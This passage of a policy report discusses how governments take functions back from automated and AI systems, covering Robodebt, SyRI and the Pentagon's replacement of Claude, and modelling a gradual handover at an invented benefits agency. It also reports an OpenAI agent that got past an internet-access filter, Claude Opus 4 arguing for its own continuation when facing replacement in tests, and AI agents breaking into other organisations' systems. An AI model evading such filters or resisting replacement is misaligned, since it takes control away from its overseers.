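Most of these systems were also much simpler than current AI. Anyone could state Robodebt's main rule in a sentence and check its result with a calculator, which helped tribunals reject it. Fraud and risk scores are harder to check, but each does one job. A modern language model can search files, summarise them, write software and draft decisions for the same office, so removing it disrupts many tasks at once.

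### The Pentagon's order to stop using Claude

Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, had this wider role at the Pentagon. US intelligence and defence agencies had used it since 2024, and it was the first AI model approved for classified military networks. The company Palantir built it into Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence.

According to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report on the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline, analysts fed data from Maven, including satellite images and drone footage, into Claude and other models to identify possible targets. Officials often used the same technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. Claude could not fire a weapon, as Scientific American notes. But it helped determine what commanders read, as secretaries did for the Ming emperors, so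 the Pentagon may have ceded part of the work of choosing targets while people still gave the orders.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the restrictions in Anthropic's usage policy were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or directly see how the military used the model.

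On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department, and gave it three days to accept his terms. By Valenzuela's criterion the company did not hold a reserved domain, because its restrictions came with a product that the department had chosen to buy and could stop buying.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider, Bloomberg Government reported. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the American military kept using Claude in that war.

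### How the replacement went

Many users did not want to give up Claude. In March, Reuters journalists interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors for *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Military Times, 2026). One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Others were moving slowly, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

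Replacing the model was also technically difficult. A contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system on military networks could take 12 to 18 months, two or three times as long as the order allowed. Palantir had used Claude's coding tool to build some of Maven's workflows, so it would have to rebuild parts of its software as well as choose a new model. Developers stood to lose the agents they had made for sifting data. Staff in some offices went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

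A memo by the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, soon let units apply to keep Claude past the deadline for critical work if "no viable alternative exists", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon*. Units had to submit a plan for managing the risk. The memo also prioritised removing Anthropic's products from the most sensitive systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence.

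Officials and users disagree about what happened next. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models. He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources said the department was still using Claude in late September, including for operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. Michael had a reason to make the change sound smooth, and some of the BBC's sources were contractors who may have preferred Claude. The sources' version fits better with what Palantir had to rebuild, but outsiders cannot check either account.

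On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, just over seven months after the order and more than five weeks after the deadline. Officials have not given a total cost.

By the test this report applies to generals, Hegseth did well, because he overruled the users and they obeyed, although late. But he changed only the supplier. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI took over the contracts, and people did Claude's work themselves only when no replacement was available. Even the removal of Anthropic may not last. The California court noted in August that the government was discussing work with the company on its newer model, Mythos, and Trump met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, twice at the White House in the week before the Pentagon's announcement.

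### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed two lawsuits, one in California and one in Washington, DC, because the government had acted under two different laws. In March 2026 the California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures. According to Fortune (2026), she wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude".

Lin made her final ruling on 27 August. She accepted that the department was free to choose its AI supplier. But it had also called Anthropic a national security risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. She found that the government had done this to punish Anthropic for publicly criticising it, which violated the company's right to free speech, and that it had denied Anthropic a fair process beforehand.

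On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon, under a law that defines supply-chain risk more broadly than the one in the California case. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority held that this could count as manipulating the product even if the company meant well, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling because the law in that case required a bad motive, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The government opposed the request in November, Foretek (2026) reported.

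The lawsuits were about how severely a government may treat the supplier of an AI system it stops using, and neither court doubted that it may stop. Suppliers normally lose little by opposing a withdrawal, but a blacklist can make them lose much more. Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The blacklist thus gave the government a way to raise L in the rule for when officers intervene.

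However, Anthropic lost the work because it would not change its terms, and the penalty had little to do with resistance to withdrawal. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a supplier determined to keep a contract would behave.

### A statute in California and a pause at OpenAI

A legislature can also return a single decision to people while leaving the automated system in place. California did this in September 2026 with a law that bars employers from relying on AI alone to fire workers. Such a rule achieves little if the manager who signs, like the official with 60 files, has no time to check the AI's decision.

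The same month, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stopped some of its own systems. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September an AI agent in a training run had got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, which it defined broadly. It needed no court order or replacement because it owned and ran the models.

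Whether a developer can shut down a model that a government uses depends on who runs it. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the military had deployed it in a national security system, so the company could not have used a shutdown as a threat. An agency is more vulnerable to a shutdown if its model runs on the developer's own computers. If the developer paused that model for safety reasons, the agency might have to do the work itself the next morning, with whatever capacity it still had to do so.

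### Who could do the work afterwards

The table compares the three government withdrawals.

| | Robodebt | SyRI | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done by the system | Calculating welfare debts | Listing people suspected of fraud | Searching and summarising data, writing software, suggesting targets |
| Who forced the change | People with debts and their lawyers | Civil-society groups | President and defence secretary |
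| Time taken | About three years from heavy criticism to the end | About two years from lawsuit to ruling | Seven months from order to announced end |
| What replaced it | Same department, with evidence beyond an average | Ordinary fraud investigations | Models from other companies |
| Known cost | A$971 million to agencies, plus the settlement | Not published | Not published |

The orders from the top worked fastest because Hegseth had authority over everyone who used Claude, while people outside government had to wait for a judge. But the two slower withdrawals returned some judgement to people, and the fast one gave the work to other AI systems. This probably depended less on who started the withdrawal than on what they objected to. The Australian and Dutch courts rejected a method of making decisions, whereas Hegseth objected to a supplier's conditions and wanted to use AI more freely.

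In all three cases, people who could do the work were still there. The Australian department had collected welfare debts before 2015. Pentagon analysts had used Claude for about two years at most, and some could go back to Excel, though they worked more slowly. The operators who found the change hardest had to learn a new model's typical mistakes after months of learning Claude's. The cases therefore provide no evidence about the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear most, in which a government has to take back a function after everyone who knew how to perform it has left.

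The state of the records varied more. According to Tasmanian Times' *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the Australian government gave the royal commission more than 958,000 documents. These were enough to trace how officials had handled the warnings. The people accused of owing money often lacked records, since few people keep payslips for years, which is a good argument for the six-year limit on debt recovery that the commission recommended. The Pentagon owned its data, but many of the instructions and agents that made the data useful worked only with Claude.

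Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. Having several suppliers should make it easier for the department to drop one, but it doesn't keep staff able to work without AI. Another Pentagon official, who spoke to Vincent anonymously, now refuses to look at the team's work unless its members have run it through AI at least once.

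## Which of the strategies transfer to AI systems, step by step

An official who insists that all work first go through an AI system makes it harder for the office to do without one. Governments that reclaimed power from officers did not have this problem. When Spain's parliament took command of the armed forces away from the joint chiefs, the soldiers kept doing their jobs, and ministers needed only the right to direct them. An agency that takes benefit decisions back from an AI system also needs people to do the work.

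This changes the order of the steps more than the steps themselves. The table gives a verdict on each strategy.

| Strategy | Verdict | What is different for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Building civilian expertise | Transfers in altered form | It comes first instead of last |
| Cutting political influence before operational control | Transfers in altered form | The government separates uses of a system, since there are no posts to separate |
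| Taking over appointments | Transfers | The choices are the model, the supplier, the objectives and the updates |
| Fixing a review date in law | Transfers in altered form | Permission should lapse unless parliament renews it |
| Winning a wider majority | Transfers in altered form | It matters for the rules on who controls the system, and hiring need not wait for it |
| Tying reform to an outside body | Does not transfer to agencies at present | The European Union can penalise suppliers, but nobody rewards agencies |
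| Offering guarantees | Transfers for suppliers and agencies | Researchers dispute whether it makes sense for AI systems |
| Using a failure as an opening | Transfers | The usual response to a failure is a better model |

### Expertise comes first

In the military cases, civilians gained expertise late or not at all. Chile's defence ministry still lacks specialists, yet Chilean officers gave up their legal powers. But a government that has ceded a function to AI cannot use any other power it wins unless it has expertise in that function.

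A government needs people who can check the AI system and people who can do its work. Checking may become very hard. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) notes that delegation to bodies such as central banks works because legislatures can monitor them, assess their performance and revoke their powers. It argues that this relationship could invert if an AI system understood the legislature far better than the legislature understood the system. The ability to do the work is less vulnerable to this problem, because a caseworker can decide a disability claim from the file without knowing how the model reaches its answers.

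An invented example shows how much depends on those caseworkers. An agency decides 100,000 benefit claims a month, 95 per cent of them by AI. Fifty caseworkers decide the other 5,000, at 100 each, and another 150 caseworkers can start each month from the second month.

Suppose the minister switches the system off at the start of month one. The caseworkers leave 95,000 claims undecided that month, 80,000 the next, and so on down to 5,000 in month seven. By then 350,000 claims are waiting. From month eight the agency has enough staff for new claims, but with 1,100 caseworkers it would clear only 10,000 old ones a month and need almost three more years to finish. If it kept hiring at the same rate, it would finish in month fourteen but have twice the staff it needed for new claims.

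If the caseworkers instead take over one class of claim at a time as they arrive, no claim waits, because the AI system decides the 350,000 claims that would otherwise have piled up. That is half of all claims in those seven months.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse the system's decisions are than a caseworker's. If it gets two claims in a hundred wrong that a caseworker would have got right, the gradual plan produces 7,000 extra wrong decisions and prevents 350,000 delays. Switching the system off at once would be justified only if a wrong decision were more than fifty times as bad as a typical delay. The gradual plan is harder to justify if the system is wrong far more often, or if nobody knows its error rate.

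### Which decisions to take back first

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) proposes a "Non-Delegable Core" of decisions that governments cannot legitimately leave to algorithms, however capable. It includes decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or require moral judgment in context. For the invented agency, this suggests the following order:

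| Class of claim | Claims a month | Caseworkers decide all of them from | AI still decides that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that can end in a cut, a debt or a fraud accusation | 20,000 | Month 2 | 80,000 |
| Disability and care assessments | 30,000 | Month 4 | 50,000 |
| New claims for other benefits | 30,000 | Month 6 | 20,000 |
| Routine renewals | 20,000 | Month 8 | None |

Reviews are also a practical place to start. If the agency suspends them, some people will be overpaid for a few months, whereas suspending new claims would leave people with no income. Robodebt and SyRI were both used for reviews, which is partly why governments could stop them without having replacements ready.

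The agency should define each class by the type of claim and never by the AI system's answer. Sending caseworkers only the claims the system would refuse would cost less, but its answers would then determine which claims caseworkers saw. This is agenda control in Moon and Boudreaux's sense.

This order has a drawback, because new caseworkers learn best on easy claims and the first 150 would start on some of the most serious. The agency could instead have its fifty experienced caseworkers decide as many reviews as they can, suspend the remaining reviews, and start the newcomers on renewals. It would take longer to put people in charge of every review, but it would probably train better caseworkers.

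In an emergency, the agency cannot leave the system on while staff arrive. The supplier might pause the model for safety reasons, as OpenAI did with its own systems, or the agency might discover that someone had tampered with it. It would then have to reduce the work. If it extended all existing awards by a fixed rule, it could postpone both reviews and renewals, leaving 60,000 claims a month. The backlog would peak at 130,000 after four months and fall to 70,000 by the end of month seven.

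The agency could also prepare by keeping more caseworkers. If it started with 350 instead of 50 and postponed no claims, the backlog would peak at 175,000, half as high as before. In ordinary months, the extra 300 would stay in practice by deciding 30,000 claims that would otherwise go to the AI system.

### Taking the system out of policy before taking it out of processing

Eanes made the Portuguese councillors who led troops choose between their seats and their commands, and left the Council's legal powers for later. A government can similarly start by removing an AI system from work that shapes policy, but letting it keep processing claims. In the invented agency, the same system might write the monthly performance report, answer the minister's questions about error rates and draft next year's rules. People should take over those tasks before they take over any class of claim, because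 otherwise the minister would learn how well the system works from the system itself. A dozen analysts might be enough, so this step does not have to wait for caseworkers.

Eanes could count the five councillors who held commands, but the influence of software is harder to find. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that a system may have technical access beyond its authorisation, or may influence a person with the right to decide. It concludes that an assessment has to cover what a system can cause as well as what its operators permit. For the agency, that means testing which databases the system can reach and measuring how often officials depart from its drafts, because neither can be learned from the contract.

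### Choosing the model, the supplier, the objectives and the updates

Control of appointments transfers most directly, and in one respect it is easier with AI, because an agency can test a candidate model before appointing it. The agency can run the model on 10,000 old claims that experienced caseworkers decided, compare the answers, and reject the model if they differ too much. The test is imperfect because future claims will differ from old ones, but ministers had no comparable test for generals. Morsi, for example, had no way to find out how Sisi would behave in a crisis.

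Choosing the supplier is the most visible of these decisions, and agencies are more likely to neglect the other three. The objective determines who bears the system's mistakes. If a supplier adjusts a benefits system to reduce overpayments and changes nothing else, the system will usually refuse more people who qualify. A minister should set the balance between overpayments and wrongful refusals and publish it.

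Pion-Berlin's scale for senior promotions applies well to model updates, which are easy to overlook because they can look like maintenance. The agency's control is weakest if the supplier replaces the model whenever it likes and officials find out from changed results. Control is stronger if the supplier has to submit each new version for trial, and stronger still if the agency can refuse it and keep the old one. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the company retires models because the cost of keeping them publicly available rises roughly in line with their number. A right to refuse updates therefore needs a stated period and a price.

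None of this gives the agency control over how a developer trained the model. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite research finding that AI rules concentrate on deployment and later stages, when the effects of design choices are already hard to undo. A minister who picks among finished models is like one who appoints the generals but has no say over the military academies, which took Spain longest to reform. And as the Pentagon's switch away from Claude showed, a government can make full use of its right to choose and replace models and still leave the work with AI.

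### A permission that expires

Under Portugal's 1976 pact, the Council of the Revolution continued unless two thirds of the deputies voted to abolish it. An agency's legal permission to let an AI system decide should instead end on a fixed date unless parliament renews it.

An expiry clause would have been risky with officers, because they would have known exactly when they would be weaker. AI suppliers can lobby against an expiry date, but they cannot stage a coup over it.

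The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has weaker review dates. Under *Article 112*, the European Commission checks once a year whether to change the lists of high-risk and prohibited uses, and reports more broadly by August 2028 and every four years after that. A bad report does not cause any permission to lapse. Four years is also a long interval for this technology. The Pentagon had used Claude for only about two years when Trump ordered agencies to stop using it.

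An expiry date achieves little if the agency has too few staff to work without the system. If the invented agency still had fifty caseworkers on the day its permission to use the system ran out, members of parliament would have to choose between renewing it and leaving 95,000 claims undecided in the first month, and they would renew. The law should therefore require the agency to work for a week without the system before each vote and report how many claims its staff decided.

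Parliament also needs to know what it is renewing. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI agents, recommends a register of every delegated task, with the reasons for delegating it and its record so far. It treats any delegation missing from the register as a violation. It also warns that organisations under pressure to be productive keep delegating more, and says teams should be able to return work to people "without friction or stigma". The framework is a proposal for managing teams and has no evidence from government behind it, but the register seems useful regardless of the rest.

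### Votes from the opposition

A broad majority helped in Portugal because officers who disliked the defence law could not find a large party to take their side. With AI, a broad majority would likewise stop a supplier from waiting for the next election and lobbying a friendlier government. It also matters because restoring a function may take longer than one parliamentary term, and a new government that disagrees can stop hiring for it.

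The opposition has its own reason to take part, similar to the problem of partisan control in Turkey. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) argues that officials can use language models in rule-bound administration only if they can check the outputs against laws and procedures. Governments have therefore begun to build registers, logging requirements and review procedures. The paper warns that these reforms can also make manipulation easier after a change of government. A new government that knows exactly what reviewers check could presumably get the results it wants and still pass every check. The argument is theoretical, but it gives each party a reason to ask how the other would use the system.

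Wide agreement is therefore most needed on who may change a system's objectives and how public those changes must be. An agency can hire caseworkers without it, and if the agency waits for votes before hiring, it loses the people who could train the new staff.

### What Brussels and Washington can withhold

The EU had influence over Turkey because it could withhold a benefit that Turkish ministers and officers wanted. In 2026 the two most obvious candidates for a similar role are the EU's AI Act and the accord that six American technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September.

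The AI Act lets the Commission withhold access to the European market from suppliers. Enforcement powers that took effect on 2 August also allow fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Under *Article 93* (European Commission), the Commission may also ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and may make a provider's promises to reduce a systemic risk binding.

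But these powers apply to the companies that make models, and would affect the agencies that have ceded functions only indirectly. If the Commission recalled a model the invented agency relied on, the agency would face the emergency described above. Knowing this, the Commission might hesitate to recall it, so its threat to suppliers would be less credible if agencies lacked reversal capacity.

Agencies have duties under the EU AI Act but face little threat of enforcement for now. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a July amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which cover areas such as policing, migration and justice, to December 2027 and August 2028. Older systems for use by public authorities have until August 2030. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). By March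 2026, only eight states had named their single point of contact to the Commission, although the deadline was August 2025 (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai).

The act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but that is much less than the capacity to return their work to people. A handful of trained officials could oversee a system whose work would take a thousand people to do.

Enforcement against suppliers has started slowly too. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also demanded details from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. As of October,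 the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The same article reports that experts thought the act did not apply to the incidents, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. A Commission official thought it could apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market.

The White House accord gives the government nothing to withhold from companies that break their promises. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that the companies signed voluntarily. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee to review the audits. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.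 Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the auditing and asks who will audit the auditors, though she runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

The accord also does not restrict the government's own use of AI. On the day of the signing, President Trump ordered a new version of America.gov that would use an AI chatbot to guide people to federal services.

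An outside anchor could still influence agencies in two ways. Countries that want to join the EU have to be able to apply its laws, which now include the AI Act, so accession could again put pressure on candidate states' ministries. A national government or the EU could also make grants to agencies conditional on their working successfully for a week without the AI system. Nobody appears to offer such a grant, and governments that save money by ceding functions have little reason to ask for one. In Turkey, the reforms that limited ministers' own power depended most on the outside reward, and building reversal capacity is a reform of that kind.

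### Guarantees for suppliers and agencies

A supplier can accept money to give up the work, which makes it easier to deal with than an officer who fears a trial. The agency could pay for an orderly handover, but only after its caseworkers had decided a sample of claims using the records they received. The payment should be a single sum, because guaranteeing the supplier a minimum share of the agency's work would be like the Chilean armed forces' copper money, and about as hard to end.

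The agency needs money before the work returns to it, just as Spanish officers received their pay rise before Serra cut their posts. Its officials may also fear blame for the system's old mistakes. Spain's drafters agreed to spare anyone who reported a planned rebellion from punishment, and a similar rule could protect officials who disclose errors in past decisions. It should not cover those who ignored legal warnings, as Robodebt officials reportedly did. These proposals extrapolate from military officers to civil servants, but the two groups have similar interests in pay, careers and reputation.

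### The dispute over guarantees for AI systems

A program that sorts claims has no use for a guarantee. The dispute is about more capable systems that might act to avoid replacement.

Anthropic has reported some evidence that this is possible. In fictional test scenarios, its model Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence when it faced replacement, and engaged in what the company calls "concerning misaligned behaviors" when it had no other option. Partly for this reason, Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights (the stored numbers that make up a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement, but did not commit to acting on the preferences it recorded.

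Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept the model available to paying users and, at the model's request, gave it a place to publish essays. Anthropic says it is uncertain about the moral status of its models and makes no similar promise for others. Neither statement reports a test of whether such promises make models less likely to resist replacement, so the promises' value for safety is unproven.

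*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and argues for a contract between people and AI systems rather than freezing AI development or containing the systems. It notes that an open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and that no pause followed. That is a reasonable point about the whole industry, but it has little bearing on a single public function, which one minister can order an agency to take back.

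*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) has a more precise argument, which does not depend on the system caring about people at all. Its authors imagine a very capable AI system that wants zinc and can either buy it or steal it. Stealing pays more unless people punish it. People will carry out the punishment only if

C < H

where C is what punishing costs them and H is the harm they would suffer by letting the theft pass. If the threat is credible and the penalty is severe enough, even a system that gives human welfare no weight will trade. The paper expects this to work for a "moderately powerful" system, which leaves open what happens with a stronger one.

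Here the threat is withdrawal, and C is the loss that withdrawal would cause the government. For the invented agency with fifty caseworkers, C includes a backlog of 350,000 claims, so neither a supplier nor a capable AI system would have much reason to believe the threat. With a thousand caseworkers, C is close to zero. On this argument, a government would need reversal capacity before it could bargain with an AI system.

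*How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests having AI agents hold assets through legal entities called A-corps, so that the law could confiscate the assets of any that misbehaved. To the objection that a system might behave well only until it had enough resources to stop, the paper replies that misaligned agents would otherwise gather resources less visibly, and that A-corps which profit from trade would have an incentive to thwart rogue systems. This may be a sensible way to assign liability in commerce, but when a government is trying to take a function back, the assets would give the system the means to resist as well as a reason to behave.

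Preserving a retired model's weights carries less risk than giving it a right to keep performing a function, which would be a new prerogative. Preservation gives the model no say over any public task. If a government makes promises to AI systems at all, it should limit them to promises of this kind.

### After a failure

Spain took nearly three years to use the opening its failed coup created. After an AI system fails, the supplier can usually offer a corrected version within weeks, so the opening may close much sooner.

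The incidents of 2026 followed this pattern. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face, European officials demanded information, the Federal Trade Commission investigated AI companies, and the companies signed an accord about their own controls, but none of these steps returned a public function to people.

A government that wants to use the next failure needs to have the list of classes, the draft law and the first caseworkers ready before it happens. It should also check other agencies that use the same model, because they probably have the same fault. An unprepared minister may do harm by reacting too strongly. Switching off the whole system in the week of a scandal, for example, would leave the invented agency with its 350,000 waiting claims, and the public would probably want the system back.

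### When gradual withdrawal is the wrong choice

Taking a function back class by class works only while the staff are catching up with the system. In the invented agency, caseworkers could decide 15,000 more claims each month and the number of claims stayed the same, so the gap closed in month eight.

Suppose instead that parliament is pleased with the agency's speed and keeps giving it new benefits to administer, so its monthly claims rise by 20,000 each month. In month one the agency depends on the AI system for 95,000 claims. By month eight it receives 240,000 claims, of which its staff can decide 110,000, and it depends on the system for the other 130,000. Although it has hired as fast as it can, it is further from doing without AI than when it started.

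Claims are only part of a system's influence. Other agencies may start to rely on its output, its agents may write software that nobody else understands, and experienced caseworkers may retire. Moon and Boudreaux advise governments to track the human share of decision-making over time because no single change looks catastrophic. They intend their measures to detect when change accelerates.

A minister in this position should first stop the growth by refusing to add benefits, users or tasks to the system. If the gap then begins to shrink, gradual withdrawal is the right choice again. If the government cannot stop the growth, waiting makes every later withdrawal harder. It should then take back the most serious classes at once, suspend what it safely can, and accept a backlog in the rest.

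The same applies if a system has misled officials or acted outside its authority. The case for leaving it on for seven months depended on it being only slightly worse than a caseworker, and a system that deceives its operators may be much worse in ways they cannot measure. A more capable system with goals of its own might also use the time to make its removal harder, just as officers who expected further cuts might stage a coup before the cuts came. Nobody has shown that the systems agencies use today would do this.

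Abrupt withdrawal is also politically dangerous, because people who go months without money will blame the minister, and a successor may restore the system with fewer limits. So the minister needs to know early whether the gap is closing. Every quarter, the agency could publish the number of claims its staff could decide without the system and the number that depend on it. A minister who saw only the staff grow from fifty to 1,100 would conclude that the withdrawal was going well, even if the gap remained wide.
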